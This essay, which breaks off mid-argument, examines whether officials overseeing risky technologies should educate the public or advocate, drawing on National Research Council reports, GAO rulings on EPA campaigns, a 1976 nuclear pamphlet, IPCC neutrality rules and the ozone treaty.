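# How officials who oversee risky technologies should communicate risk: advocacy or public education

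## Informing and influencing: the choice an official faces

Risk communication is the exchange of messages about hazards among those who study them, those who control them and those who may be harmed by them. Officials who oversee dangerous technologies do this often, and they have to decide how far to go beyond explaining the evidence. Suppose the head of an environmental agency learns that many houses in one region have high levels of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground and can cause lung cancer. She can publish the measurements and explain what they mean for health. She can also advise every household to buy a test kit. Or she can campaign in the newspapers and the legislature for a law requiring owners to test a house before they sell it.

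Publishing and explaining the measurements is public education, which is official communication that aims to help people understand a risk and their options without steering them to one option. Pressing for the law is advocacy, which aims to win support for a particular belief, action, policy or law. The advice about test kits is a recommendation, because it names a preferred measure and gives reasons for it without campaigning for it. A recommendation counts as a mild form of advocacy because the official has already narrowed the householder's choice.

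Scholars disagree about whether advocacy comes in degrees. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) found that some think a scientist either advocates or does not, some sort experts into distinct roles, and some place messages on a continuum. Simon Donner proposed the continuum in *Finding your place on the science – advocacy continuum* (2014), drawing on the climate scientist Stephen Schneider's earlier concern that scientists have to be both honest about the limits of what they know and effective in conveying the danger. Donner's scale runs from messages with little value judgment to messages with a lot. It suits officials better than a yes-or-no test because most official statements contain at least some value judgment.

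For an experiment, Beall and colleagues wrote three versions of an opinion article, all with the same facts about the dangers and costs of flu. One version gave only those facts. The second also asked for a law to post signs about hand washing in restaurants and public buildings. The third, in otherwise identical words, asked for a law requiring all Americans to get a flu shot every year. A separate group of Americans rated how controversial the two measures were on a five-point scale, giving the signs 1.81 and the compulsory shots 4.10. An official therefore has to consider how divisive a measure is as well as how hard to push for it.

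### From information to deception

All these definitions depend on the official's aim, which the audience cannot see. Sometimes the official has two aims at once. When a US agency finishes making a rule, for example, its staff write a document that both summarises the evidence and defends the decision. *Improving Risk Communication* (1989), a report by the National Research Council, which conducts studies for the US National Academy of Sciences, therefore focuses on techniques. It arranges the ways of building a risk message along a line from pure information to deception.

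Purely informing people means giving them only what they need to choose according to their own values. A householder with radon in her basement needs to know roughly how much it adds to her chance of cancer and what a repair would cost, but she doesn't need the risk to three decimal places.

Highlighting comes next, and it is unavoidable because no readable message has room for everything. A pamphlet that gives the number of deaths from a chemical but omits the illnesses highlights the deaths, and readers tend to give more weight to the information a message presents.

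Framing changes how people see the same facts. The council's example is a study of an imaginary vaccine that cuts the chance of catching a disease from 20 percent to 10 percent. People liked it less when told that it worked in half of cases than when told that it gave full protection against one of two equally likely strains, though the reduction in risk is identical. Uncertainty is a harder problem because neither way of presenting it is neutral. An official who gives only a best estimate hides what experts do not know. If she gives the whole range, readers may conclude that a disaster is "possible" even where every expert thinks it extremely unlikely.

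Comparing risks is also a kind of framing. An official who says that living near a chemical plant is safer than driving to work may only want to give a sense of scale. But she may also be implying that anyone who drives has no grounds to object to the plant, which does not follow from the comparison.

A writer moves closer to influence when she selects facts to make a case. She may cite only the studies on one side, rebut a weak version of the opposing argument, or number her points so that they look stronger. Appeals to authority are harder to place. People without time to study a question reasonably want to know where the experts stand, so a fair account of expert opinion is close to information. Quoting the scientists who agree and omitting equally qualified ones who disagree is much closer to influence. The council uses smoking to illustrate appeals to emotion. The statement that cigarettes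 cause emphysema conveys the same information with or without a film of a patient in the last stage of the disease, but the film changes its effect.

The council borrowed a definition of deception that covers lying, but also withholding information, exaggerating, and leaving a vital qualification out of a true statement, when the purpose is to make people believe something false. That purpose separates a misleading omission from ordinary highlighting, though the two can look alike to an observer.

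The committee agreed that officials may always inform the public but may never deceive it. After much debate, it gave up on firm rules for anything in between and adopted a working principle that the closer a technique comes to deception, the clearer its public purpose has to be. It trusted procedure more than style guides, because researchers knew too little about how messages mislead to write a complete guide. For example, critics with different views who read a draft before release will catch some of the bias that its writers miss.

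### Personal action and public debate

The National Research Council treated personal action and public debate as two separate settings for risk communication. A homeowner deciding whether to test for radon can act alone. Whether the law should make sellers test is a question for public debate, where many people have a say, including legislators, regulators, companies and voters, and the outcome binds all of them.

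Success means something different in each. Public education has succeeded if a householder reads the figures, understands them and decides to live with the gas. The council made the same point about smokers and skydivers, so it rejected behaviour change as a test of whether people have made an informed choice, though a campaign's organisers will naturally judge their own work by it. In public debate, success means that the people involved understand the issue better and are satisfied that they know enough. Accurate information doesn't help people who reject it because they distrust the source, so the second condition is necessary even though officials may find it unfair.

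A dispute over a waste plant in Greensboro, North Carolina, shows how much plain explanation can help in a public debate. One company had failed to site a hazardous waste facility there after residents, unable to get answers, organised against it. Another company, ECOFLO, applied in 1984. Its local manager answered questions in detail, showed neighbours and reporters round the existing plant, and changed the plans after hearing from the fire department and others. The final hearing lasted 15 minutes. The council admitted that this was an easier case than most, since the plant would reduce the amount of toxic material in the area, and the speaker was a company seeking a permit, not an official.

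Officials who try to influence personal action often meet little resistance. In the 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency campaigned to get people to test their homes for radon and sometimes to alter them at considerable expense. Its only authority for this was its general mandate to protect the environment, yet the public largely welcomed the campaign. The surgeon general's 1988 mass mailing about AIDS met with wide acceptance and even gratitude.

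In 1976, shortly before Californians voted in a referendum on the future of nuclear power, the San Francisco office of a federal energy agency distributed 78,000 pamphlets defending the industry's safety. Congress's auditors wrote a critical report, members of Congress were furious, and the agency damaged its credibility further with evasive answers.

Officials' attempts to influence people can do harm even in a public debate, where people know that speakers have interests and can compare one with another, because they do not expect the government to take sides. Citizens hold officials and tax-funded messages to a stricter standard than lobby groups. In a referendum or a fight over a bill, citizens are also deciding what the government may do, so an agency that campaigns is trying to influence the people it answers to. The council did not rule out advocacy by officials altogether, but it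 thought that they overstep most easily when a subject is already controversial or when the government seems to be interfering with free political expression. Officials have more room to advocate after a decision, when the public expects them to justify it. The council could also see a case for some advocacy before a decision, and it cited the officials who pressed the highest levels of the US government to support a treaty against the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

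How much pressure people accept depends on the issue as well as the setting. Within personal action, the committee expected less argument over vaccinating children against diphtheria than against swine flu, and less over condoms to prevent AIDS than over condoms to prevent pregnancy. People accept more pressure when the science is firm, when children are at risk, or when the behaviour harms others, as drunk driving does. Their support can also depend on who is threatened. The council noted that public support for AIDS prevention messages was minimal while the disease seemed to threaten only gay men, Haitians and drug users, and that it rose quickly once children, heterosexual adults and hospital patients seemed to be in danger. These are the committee's interpretations of cases, not experimental results, and its members disagreed about some of the cases.

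### Assessing a risk and managing it

The distinction between explaining and recommending follows an older one in regulation. The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983) separated risk assessment, which estimates how large a risk is, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. Its chapter *The Nature of Risk Assessment* defines these terms and divides assessment into four steps. Assessors ask whether a substance causes harm, how the harm grows with the dose, and how much of the substance people take in, then combine the answers to estimate how many people will fall ill. Management also considers costs, politics and engineering, and it "necessarily requires the use of value judgments" about matters such as how much risk is acceptable. For example, a family can't decide from a radon measurement alone whether a small reduction in risk is worth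 the price of a new ventilation system.

Assessing risk also involves judgment. For most chemicals there are no useful data on people, so toxicologists give high doses to rats or mice and use the results to estimate the effects of the lower doses people encounter. The largest such study at the time used 24,000 animals, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raises tumours by 1 percent, but regulators often worry about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Several curves fit the animal data reasonably well but diverge widely at low doses, so the assessor must choose among them partly on biological grounds. If an official reports the result from one curve as "the risk", her readers cannot see that she made a choice.

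The 1983 committee traced the basic problem to missing data, which no reorganisation would supply, and it did not propose moving assessment into separate organisations. The distinction is therefore between tasks, and a single official may do both in the same press conference.

### Four roles for experts

In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, political scientist Roger Pielke sorts experts by how they affect the range of options open to decision-makers. The pure scientist does research and stays out of policy, though Pielke doubts that such a person really exists. The science arbiter answers decision-makers' factual questions, such as how many lung cancers a given limit on radon would prevent. The issue advocate tries to narrow the options, often to one. The honest broker tries to clarify or widen them. On radon, an honest broker might give the legislature a list of options,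 including doing nothing, free test kits, grants for repairs and compulsory tests, with the likely consequences of each. Pielke compares this role to a travel website, which shows customers their options without recommending one.

Pielke's scheme rests partly on a disagreement about democracy. A reviewer in American Scientist explained that Pielke names one view after James Madison. In it, experts use their knowledge to serve some interest and compete like everyone else. The other view, named after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, has experts use their knowledge to clarify the options for those who decide. Much of the disagreement over whether officials should campaign is between these two views.

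Public education covers the work of the arbiter and the honest broker. An official who makes even a gentle recommendation becomes an issue advocate. Pielke accepts this, because he regards advocacy as fundamental to a healthy democracy, but he objects to the "stealth issue advocate", who hides a preference behind science. The radon official would become one if she told legislators that her measurements *require* a law. The National Research Council had warned that persuasion disguised as information works best while nobody notices it, and can damage the speaker's credibility once somebody does.

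Pielke wrote about scientists and other experts, so his roles need some adjustment for the head of an agency. He thinks that a single person can hardly act as arbiter or honest broker on a heated issue, and that committees and authoritative bodies do it better. That favours a published assessment over a director's speech. According to *Devaluing Science*, an essay in The New Atlantis, the honest broker also has no stake in the outcome, which is hard to claim for an official whose budget would grow if a proposed law passed. The right role also depends on the problem. Pielke contrasts an approaching tornado with national abortion policy. Everyone in a tornado's path wants to survive, so few will resent an order to take shelter, but experts cannot settle people's disagreements about abortion. Advising people to test for radon is more like a tornado warning than campaigning for compulsory tests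 is.

### Regulators, investigators and assessment bodies

What an official can reasonably say also depends on her organisation's powers. A regulator can make or enforce binding rules, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for American aviation. An investigator, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, finds the causes of accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* explains that Congress made the board independent of the Department of Transportation so that it could criticise the department's rules and oversight without a conflict of interest. An assessment body measures or summarises a risk for others to act on, but cannot make rules.

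The same sentence can mean different things depending on who says it. "Airlines should fit this device" is routine from the Safety Board, whose job is to make recommendations and which can get a device fitted only by persuading others. Airlines may take the same statement from a regulator as notice of a coming rule. An assessment body that makes it has moved from assessing the risk to managing it, and may have exceeded its remit.

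Most government bodies that test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are assessment bodies. They include Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US equivalent, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). AISI "is not a regulator itself", according to a UK Parliament document. It sees new models before release because companies agree to share them, as IBTimes UK reported in *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, places binding duties on developers.

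## What the law and the office allow

An official has to know what the law lets her say before she asks whether saying it would be wise. In the United States, five questions cover most of the ground:

1. Does the message name the agency as its source?
2. Does the message praise the agency or its leaders?
3. Is a bill on the subject pending in Congress?
4. Does the message ask the public to contact legislators?
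5. Does any statute tell the agency to promote something, or forbid it to?

The questions about sources, praise, bills and appeals come from conditions Congress attaches to federal money, so they apply to a reactor regulator and a forestry department alike. The answer to the question about the agency's own statute differs for each agency, and officials outside the United States face some version of that question too.

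### Conditions on federal money

Congress has included some form of ban on "publicity or propaganda" in its spending laws since 1951. *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* (2026), a guide by the advocacy group Protect Democracy, sets out the current version, which forbids agencies to use appropriated money for publicity or propaganda inside the United States unless Congress has authorised it. Read literally, the ban would rule out many press releases. In practice, agencies rely on the interpretation of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which has tried to leave them room to explain their work. The GAO objects to purely partisan material unrelated to an agency's duties, to self-aggrandisement (publicity obviously meant to inflate the importance of the agency or its head), and to covert propaganda, which an agency writes but which appears to come from someone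 else.

An agency that breaks the ban also violates the Antideficiency Act, because it has spent money it did not legally have. It must report the violation to the president, Congress and the head of GAO. The officials responsible can lose pay or their jobs, and anyone who broke the law knowingly and wilfully faces a fine of up to $5,000, up to two years in prison, or both. There is no minimum sum. In a 2017 decision on similar restrictions, GAO advised that any use of agency resources counts, which Protect Democracy takes to include a single retweet.

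A government message that names its source can still be unlawful because of its content. In September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, the US government began running television advertisements that celebrated President Trump. Each ended with the words "Paid for by the U.S. Government", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Taxpayers have funded nearly $1.5 million in pro-Trump ads* (2026). The White House called them public service announcements. Legal experts replied that such announcements normally help people use a particular programme, which these did not, and they also saw a possible breach of the law on government employees' political activity, which is separate from the propaganda ban. On 11 October a federal judge in New York issued a temporary order that the government stop airing the advertisements for two weeks. The judge found that the plaintiffs, who relied partly on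 the propaganda ban, were likely enough to win, according to Gulf News' *Judge orders the Trump administration to cancel taxpayer-funded promotional TV ads*. A second judge blocked the campaign on 28 October, as Common Dreams reported in *Siding With DNC a Week Before Midterms* (2026). An advertisement that tells householders where to get a radon test is very different from these, but one that dwells on the wisdom of the agency's director is closer to them.

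A companion ban in the same spending laws covers grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators about a bill. GAO finds a violation when a bill is pending and an agency has clearly appealed to the public to contact members of Congress for or against it. The appeal does not have to name the bill. In the 1970s, the Maritime Administration ran advertisements encouraging people to tell Congress they wanted a strong merchant marine. A bill that would have affected the merchant marine was pending, and GAO reasoned that a congressman would take the resulting letters as support for it. In 2012, GAO found no violation when the Consumer Product Safety Commission had encouraged someone by email to contact Congress about one of the commission's rules, because there was no relevant bill.

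Agencies can do a lot to promote a policy without making such an appeal. While Congress was considering health-care reform, the Department of Health and Human Services built a web page that argued for the administration's position and let visitors sign a letter of support to the president. GAO found no violation, because the letter went to the president and did not ask anyone to contact Congress. In a 2017 speech, however, the secretary of agriculture urged state foresters to contact Congress in favour of a permanent way of paying for firefighting, and the department repeated the remarks in a press release. Almost three years later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Agriculture—Anti-Lobbying Provisions* (2020) found that both the speech and the press release were unlawful.

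Some agencies' spending laws have stricter wording. The law that funded the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 2015 also forbade any activity that "in any way tends to promote public support or opposition" to a pending legislative proposal, except in communications to Congress. So an official needs to read her own agency's spending law as well as the general one.

### The water rule of 2015

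In March 2014 the EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers proposed a rule defining which streams and wetlands the Clean Water Act protects. Farm groups attacked it, 231 members of the House asked the agencies to withdraw it, and the EPA defended it on social media. A Senate committee chairman then asked GAO whether the EPA's campaign was legal. GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency--Application of Publicity or Propaganda and Anti-Lobbying Provisions* (2015) is useful because it found that only some of the several ways the EPA had promoted the rule were unlawful.

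The EPA's worst trouble came from its use of Thunderclap, a website that posted the same message on many people's social media accounts at once. The agency set up a page there under its own name and logo and asked the public to sign up. If 500 people did, Thunderclap would post a message beginning "Clean water is important to me. I support EPA's efforts to protect it" on each of their accounts. The message went out on 980 accounts at 2 p.m. on 29 September 2014, while the agency was still taking public comments on the rule. Thunderclap estimated that these accounts had about 1.8 million friends and followers in total.

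GAO called this covert propaganda. The 980 supporters knew that the EPA had written the message, but the friends it was meant for saw only someone they knew expressing a view. GAO compared the supporters to television stations that had broadcast ready-made news videos they knew came from the federal Medicare agency, while viewers were unaware of the source. It drew the same parallel with editorials that the Small Business Administration had written for newspapers to print as their own. The EPA had also disguised its authorship by writing in the voice of a private citizen who supported the agency.

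A second campaign, #DitchtheMyth, also supplied ready-made tweets, and GAO found it lawful. The tweets corrected claims about the rule, such as that it would regulate groundwater. Each ended with the account name @EPAWater, which was enough to show readers the source.

Another campaign, #CleanWaterRules, invited people to post photographs of themselves with a reason they valued clean water, while the agency's accounts described the benefits of "our new rule". GAO decided that this was not self-aggrandisement, because the posts praised the rule and "our" simply indicated who had made it. Agencies may therefore be openly enthusiastic about their own policies.

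The lobbying violation was in a blog post that launched #CleanWaterRules in April 2015. An EPA communications director wrote that as a surfer he did not want to get sick from pollution, and that brewers need clean water. He linked the surfing remark to an article by the Surfrider Foundation and the brewing remark to a page of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), both environmental groups. The Surfrider article appeared beside a prompt to tell Congress to stop interfering with clean water, and the NRDC page had a large button leading to a form letter to senators. Several bills to block the rule were pending. GAO held that the EPA had associated itself with these appeals by choosing to link to them, and that it remained responsible for as long as it kept the links up.

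The EPA (2016) rejected all of this in a formal reply. It pointed out that supporters could rewrite everything in the Thunderclap message except the link to the agency's website. They each had to read about the campaign, review the draft and authorise the post, so in the agency's view they had adopted the opinion as their own rather than relayed it. The EPA also cited a decision in which GAO found that the Defense Department had not engaged in propaganda when it gave talking points to retired officers who appeared on television as analysts. As for the links, the EPA argued that GAO had always required a clear appeal by the agency itself. Its blog post contained none, and a reader needed two clicks to reach the letter to senators. The EPA added that no one could show that Surfrider's prompt had existed when the blog post went up. It also argued that if agencies were responsible for later changes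 to other people's pages, an employee could break the law without doing anything.

The EPA's reply is weak on Thunderclap. Supporters were free to edit the message, but friends who read the finished post still could not tell that a federal agency had drafted it. The retired officers are not a close parallel either, because the Defense Department had tried to influence what they thought but, according to GAO, had not given them a particular message to deliver. The EPA had a better case on the links. GAO admitted that it was unclear when parts of the linked pages had appeared, and it offered no firm test for distinguishing an endorsement from a citation. But the EPA still had both links up in December 2015, months after GAO had begun asking about them.

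The EPA concluded that it had broken no law, disciplined nobody and took no further steps. Lubbers (2015), a professor of administrative law, described GAO's conclusion in *GAO Finds EPA Actions in WOTUS Rulemaking to Violate Anti-Propaganda and Anti-Lobbying* as technically non-binding but weighty, and expected opponents to use it if they challenged the rule in court. He advised agencies not to link to advocacy groups at all. He also noted an awkward effect of the propaganda ban. The more openly an agency identifies itself as the source of a message, the more it risks seeming to praise itself.

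Lubbers's other worry, largely separate from the spending laws, was that gathering supporters encouraged people to see rulemaking as a vote and made it look as though the agency had decided before asking for comments. An agency is supposed to weigh the arguments in comments, not count them, but when the EPA issued the final rule, it announced that it had received over a million comments and that most were favourable. A regulator with a proposed rule out for comment therefore has a reason, which an investigator or an assessment body lacks, to avoid campaigning.

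### Speaking to Congress

Under all of these rules, an official may still tell legislators what she wants. The grassroots lobbying ban exempts presentations to Congress. The Anti-Lobbying Act of 1919 forbids using federal money for advertisements, letters and other devices meant to influence members of Congress on legislation. But it lets officials answer a member who asks for their views and send Congress requests for laws or money through "the proper official channels", which often means that superiors clear the text first. Fisher observed in *Executive Lobbying* that the Act allows for both the need for executive lobbying and the need to limit it.

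In 2002 Congress widened the Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Congress with Appropriated Funds*, it now appears to apply to anyone who receives federal money and to attempts to influence any level of government. But the Justice Department has long read the Act narrowly. In a 1989 opinion, it concluded that the Act was aimed mainly at large publicly funded campaigns to generate letters to Congress, and that officials were free to argue for the administration's policies in speeches and articles.

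If her superiors agree, the official with the radon measurements can therefore testify that sellers should have to test their houses, tell a senator which of two bills would prevent more cancers, and make the same case to the public in an article under her own name and title. She may not use the article to ask readers to phone their senators while a bill is pending, or ghostwrite it for a local doctor. The National Transportation Safety Board's particular role gives it more freedom than most agencies have to press for its recommendations.

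### A biased pamphlet that broke almost no rules

The tests for covert authorship and grassroots lobbying have little to do with whether a message is fair. The nuclear safety pamphlets that a federal energy agency circulated before California's June 1976 referendum show how poor a guide to fairness these tests can be.

The agency, the Energy Research and Development Administration, said it had produced the pamphlet, *Shedding Light on Facts About Nuclear Energy*, to raise morale among contractors' employees working on a new type of reactor. The programme had about 6,750 of these employees, and they had already received the text in a newsletter. The agency printed 100,000 copies anyway and sent 78,600 to its offices and contractors in California between February and April. GAO (1976) found that under 10 percent of the California copies had reached employees in the programme. Over three-quarters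 of the copies it could account for had gone to organisations with no link to the agency's nuclear work, including the 7-Up Bottling Company. One company executive told his staff that the pamphlet was circulating because of the referendum, and urged those who agreed with a no vote to share it with neighbours and friends.

The pamphlet listed "myths" about nuclear power and answered them with "facts", several of which GAO found misleading. It stated that key safety systems "are tested periodically to assure they will work if needed". Operators checked that the systems would switch on, but the emergency core cooling system, which is meant to stop the fuel melting if a reactor loses its coolant, had never been tested on an operating reactor under accident conditions. The pamphlet also said that future generations would not have to manage nuclear waste, though the agency had neither a commercial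 method of solidifying the waste nor a site for it. It implied that nuclear plants had recently produced 15 to almost 30 percent more of their potential output than oil or coal plants, but the agency later put the advantage over coal at less than 3 percent.

GAO called the pamphlet propaganda, but the only rules it found broken were printing regulations that limited how many free copies an agency could hand out. GAO's *Distribution of nuclear energy pamphlet by Energy Research and Development Administration* (1976) gives its lawyers' reasons. The lobbying laws of the time dealt with Congress, and the propaganda clause that applied to the agency that year covered only bills before Congress, but the vote at issue was a state referendum. A group of scientists had argued that the First Amendment forbids the government to make taxpayers pay for one side of a ballot question. The courts had not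 adopted that view, and one appeals court had said that governments may spend money to publish their positions on controversial subjects.

GAO found no evidence that the agency had deliberately distributed the pamphlets to defeat the referendum, which failed by two to one. But GAO's later report, *Federal Attempts to Influence the Outcome of the June 1976 California Nuclear Referendum* (1978), found that the agency had increased its exhibits, publications and speeches in the state before the vote, and that senior officials had meant to show nuclear power in a favourable light and avoid discussing its drawbacks objectively. GAO again found nothing illegal, because no federal statute barred agencies from trying to influence a state referendum.

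An official could not rely on that today, since the wider Anti-Lobbying Act may well cover a campaign against a state ballot measure. The general propaganda ban might still not cover the pamphlet, which carried the agency's insignia and promoted a technology more than the agency itself. The agency's own review procedure would have stopped it. The public affairs office normally checked publications for accuracy and balance, but the reactor division treated the pamphlet as an internal document and never sent it there. Officials in that office told GAO that they considered it biased and unfit for release. The agency responded by requiring the office to review anything that could reach the public, which was probably a better safeguard than any of the statutes.

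### Mandates to promote and mandates to regulate

The energy agency's sympathies dated back to its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1954 Congress had made the commission responsible for both encouraging civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. By the early 1970s many critics believed that the commission was too protective of the industry to police it. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over its research and development, and a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety from January 1975.

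The development agency's statute required it to spread information about energy and called for the development of all energy sources "consistent with warranted priorities". It did not require the agency to favour nuclear power. The scientists' group therefore argued that a one-sided pamphlet went beyond the agency's powers. GAO's lawyers disagreed, because slanted publicity does not prove that an agency has neglected other sources of energy. Courts and auditors seldom seem to read a general mandate as a duty of balance, though they are also slow to treat it as permission for one-sided advocacy. In 2015 the EPA cited a law that had set up its office of environmental education, and GAO answered that the law gave the agency no specific authority to override the propaganda ban.

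Congress can authorise officials to try to change people's behaviour. The National Research Council regarded the warnings on cigarette packets as the clearest case, because Congress debated the wording and put it into law. A health official who repeats those warnings is trying to change behaviour, as elected representatives have already decided she should.

For decades the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could say that promoting nuclear power was not its job, but its position is now harder to describe. It used to explain how it judged a reactor safe, defend its decisions, and leave the question of whether the country should build more reactors to Congress, the president and the Department of Energy. In 2024 the ADVANCE Act required it to rewrite its mission statement to include regulating efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The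 statement the commission adopted in January 2025 presents enabling the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology as the way it protects the public. In May 2025 an executive order went further and directed the commission to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety.

These changes are mainly about how the commission regulates. The 2024 Act told the commission to stay consistent with the laws of 1954 and 1974, so the Act did not recreate the Atomic Energy Commission. A commissioner can now cite the benefits of nuclear power as a reason to license quickly, but is still not instructed to persuade the public to want reactors. Senator Edward Markey, one of two senators who voted against the bill, objected that the commission's duty is to regulate, not to facilitate. Even if the commission's safety judgments do not change, people who hear it talk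 about enabling deployment have more reason to wonder whether it is impartial. Its leaders would be wise to keep statements about safety separate from statements about benefits.

### The climate panel's neutrality rule

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, must keep its reports neutral on policy under its governing principles, though the reports may deal objectively with matters that bear on particular policies. People usually summarize this by saying that the panel should be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive.

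In practice, this leads the panel to make conditional statements. Its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming found that in scenarios with little or no overshoot of that limit, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030. A government that wants to meet the limit learns roughly what it would take. The panel does not tell governments to pursue the limit, or to choose a carbon tax over a ban on coal.

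The rule is easier to apply to a report than to a person. In 2009 an AFP journalist asked Rajendra Pachauri, then the panel's chair, about a campaign to bring carbon dioxide in the atmosphere below 350 parts per million. Pachauri said that as chair he could take no position, because the panel does not make recommendations, but that as a human being he fully supported the goal. His answer was honest, but the journalist had asked him because he was the chair, and probably few readers separated his personal view from his role.

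The following year the United Nations and the panel asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the panel worked. The panel had just admitted an embarrassing error about how soon Himalayan glaciers could disappear. Most of the review dealt with management and the handling of evidence, but the reviewers also noted criticism of the panel's leaders for public statements that seemed to advocate particular climate policies. They concluded that straying into advocacy could only hurt the panel's credibility, though this was their judgment and not an experimental result. They recommended a communications strategy with guidelines on who could speak for the panel and how.

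In 2011 the panel adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and set up an executive committee, and in 2012 it approved a communications strategy. Those who speak for the panel are now supposed to keep to the content of its approved reports and avoid statements that people could take for advocacy. Its hundreds of authors can still give their own opinions if they make clear they are not speaking for the panel. This rule suits a body made up mostly of volunteers with other jobs, but it is harder on a full-time director, who has no other position to speak from.

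### British civil servants

In Britain the main restriction on officials comes from their duty to serve the government of the day. The Civil Service Code, which has a basis in a 2010 statute, requires integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Civil servants must give ministers evidence-based advice, including inconvenient facts, and must not knowingly mislead ministers, Parliament or anyone else. They must also serve governments of any party equally well and may not obstruct a policy once ministers have decided on it.

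Impartiality in this sense allows British civil servants to write and run campaigns for government policies, and they often do. Under official guidance, the material should be objective and explanatory, not polemical or party political. They do not campaign for policies of their own. A British official who wanted compulsory radon tests would argue for them to her minister in private, as forcefully as she liked, and the minister would decide whether to argue for them in public. Even before a parliamentary committee, civil servants give evidence on behalf of ministers under the government's guidance, so they can explain a policy and the evidence behind it but not say that they would have preferred another. Telling Congress that the law needs changing is an ordinary part of an American agency head's job, provided her superiors approve, but her British counterpart would normally leave such a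 statement to the minister.

Public bodies that are more independent of ministers often have their own codes and more freedom to speak. AISI, however, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. If its director publicly called for an AI law that ministers had not endorsed, that would be hard to reconcile with the Code.

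## Arguments for and against advocacy by officials

Even if the law lets an official campaign for a safety measure and her superiors do not object, she still has to decide whether she should. The 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer is a useful test of the arguments, because American officials took sides on it and the treaty turned out well.

### The ozone treaty

In May 1985 scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer, which protects life on Earth from the sun's ultraviolet rays. They blamed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigeration and many other products. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group at George Washington University, used declassified records to reconstruct the argument that followed inside the Reagan administration. The EPA and the State Department wanted a treaty that would freeze CFCs, cut them by 20 percent, and later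 cut them by about another 30 percent. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and officials from several other departments opposed the later cut, and early in 1987 they began reopening basic questions about the science. The EPA and the State Department replied that a treaty that stopped at 20 percent could be worse than none, because people would think governments had solved the problem.

In May 1987 the president's Council of Economic Advisers, initially sceptical of regulation, estimated that the freeze and the first cut would avoid about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. The further cut would save another 78,700 lives and also seemed worth the cost. On 18 June the head of the EPA, Lee Thomas, and the deputy secretary of state urged Reagan to support a strong treaty. Reagan wrote in his diary that he did not yet have the answers. By 24 June he had initialled every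 option that the two agencies supported. Governments adopted the treaty, the Montreal Protocol, that September.

Thomas also put pressure on other countries. In the EPA Alumni Association's *Interview with Lee Thomas* (2012), he recalled saying that if the talks failed, he would try to restrict American imports of any product containing CFCs. He doubted he could have done it, but Japan "came to the table after that". When Reagan signed the protocol in April 1988, Thomas promised in the EPA's *Lee M. Thomas Statement on U.S. Ratification of the Montreal Protocol* (1988) to contact his counterpart in every signatory country to encourage ratification. By October he wanted a total ban within ten years, though the treaty required only a 50 percent cut. According to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Chief Wants Ban on Chlorofluorcarbons*, new evidence suggested that the threat was greater than scientists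 had thought.

Nobody knows how much the officials' advocacy mattered. The National Security Archive calls Reagan's change of mind "something of a mystery". The chief American negotiator credited private interventions by the secretary of state, and the economists' figures probably helped. Advocacy is also easy to approve of when the advocate turned out to be right, but officials campaigning for a mistaken measure would presumably have felt just as sure.

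### The case for advocacy

An agency's staff often see a danger before anyone else. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025) interviewed 47 American and British climate scientists for *Advocacy*. One scientist compared a colleague who keeps quiet to a doctor who does not tell a patient she has cancer. The comparison fits officials even better, since the public pays them to look for dangers.

But a doctor who gives the diagnosis and explains the treatments has done her duty, and the patient still chooses. Another of the scientists did the same, giving public talks about the harm but leaving people to decide for themselves and vote. Seeing a danger first is a good reason to warn people early and loudly, but it doesn't establish which remedy they should prefer. Messling and colleagues also describe how an expert can slide into campaigning. She presents her findings, sees no change in policy, and concludes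 that the policymakers didn't understand her, when they may have understood and disagreed.

A second argument is that when officials stay silent, they leave the debate to people with money at stake. Companies that would pay for a rule can hire lobbyists, but the people it would save from skin cancer in thirty years don't organise because they don't know who they are. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the chemical industry looked for a supporter inside the Reagan administration and found Hodel. Some of the climate scientists also said that silence is not neutral, and one said that people had taken his silence as support for the other side.

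The usual answer is that an official can correct false claims without backing any measure. Many scientists who worried about advocacy still saw correcting false claims as part of their job. Other people can also campaign. The NRDC says it learned that Hodel favoured a "personal protection plan" over a treaty and told reporters that this meant hats and sunglasses, and that public opinion then turned firmly against CFCs. Relying on other campaigners makes much less sense when no campaign group has noticed the danger. But even then, the official represents more people than the likely victims. The law professor McGarity (1986) pointed out in *Risk and Trust* that the public also has an interest in the benefits of risky technologies, so an agency that favours one side will lose trust even if that side is a public interest group.

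Others argue that officials cannot avoid steering people, so they may as well do it openly. One climate scientist recalled a colleague who insisted that he only gave the facts, and asked why he had joined that particular controversy and picked those facts out of a billion. Some of the steering happens when experts estimate the risk, before anyone announces it. McGarity cites two biostatisticians who recommended a curve for estimating cancer risk at low doses and rejected a shallower one because it would take too many products off the market. An official who presented their estimate as plain science would have been passing on their views about regulation. Dudley, who directed a university centre on regulation, complained to Congress about the opposite bias. She argued that the EPA's policy was to err towards overstating risk, so it made one-sided choices at each step of an assessment and then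 reported precise-sounding results that hid those choices.

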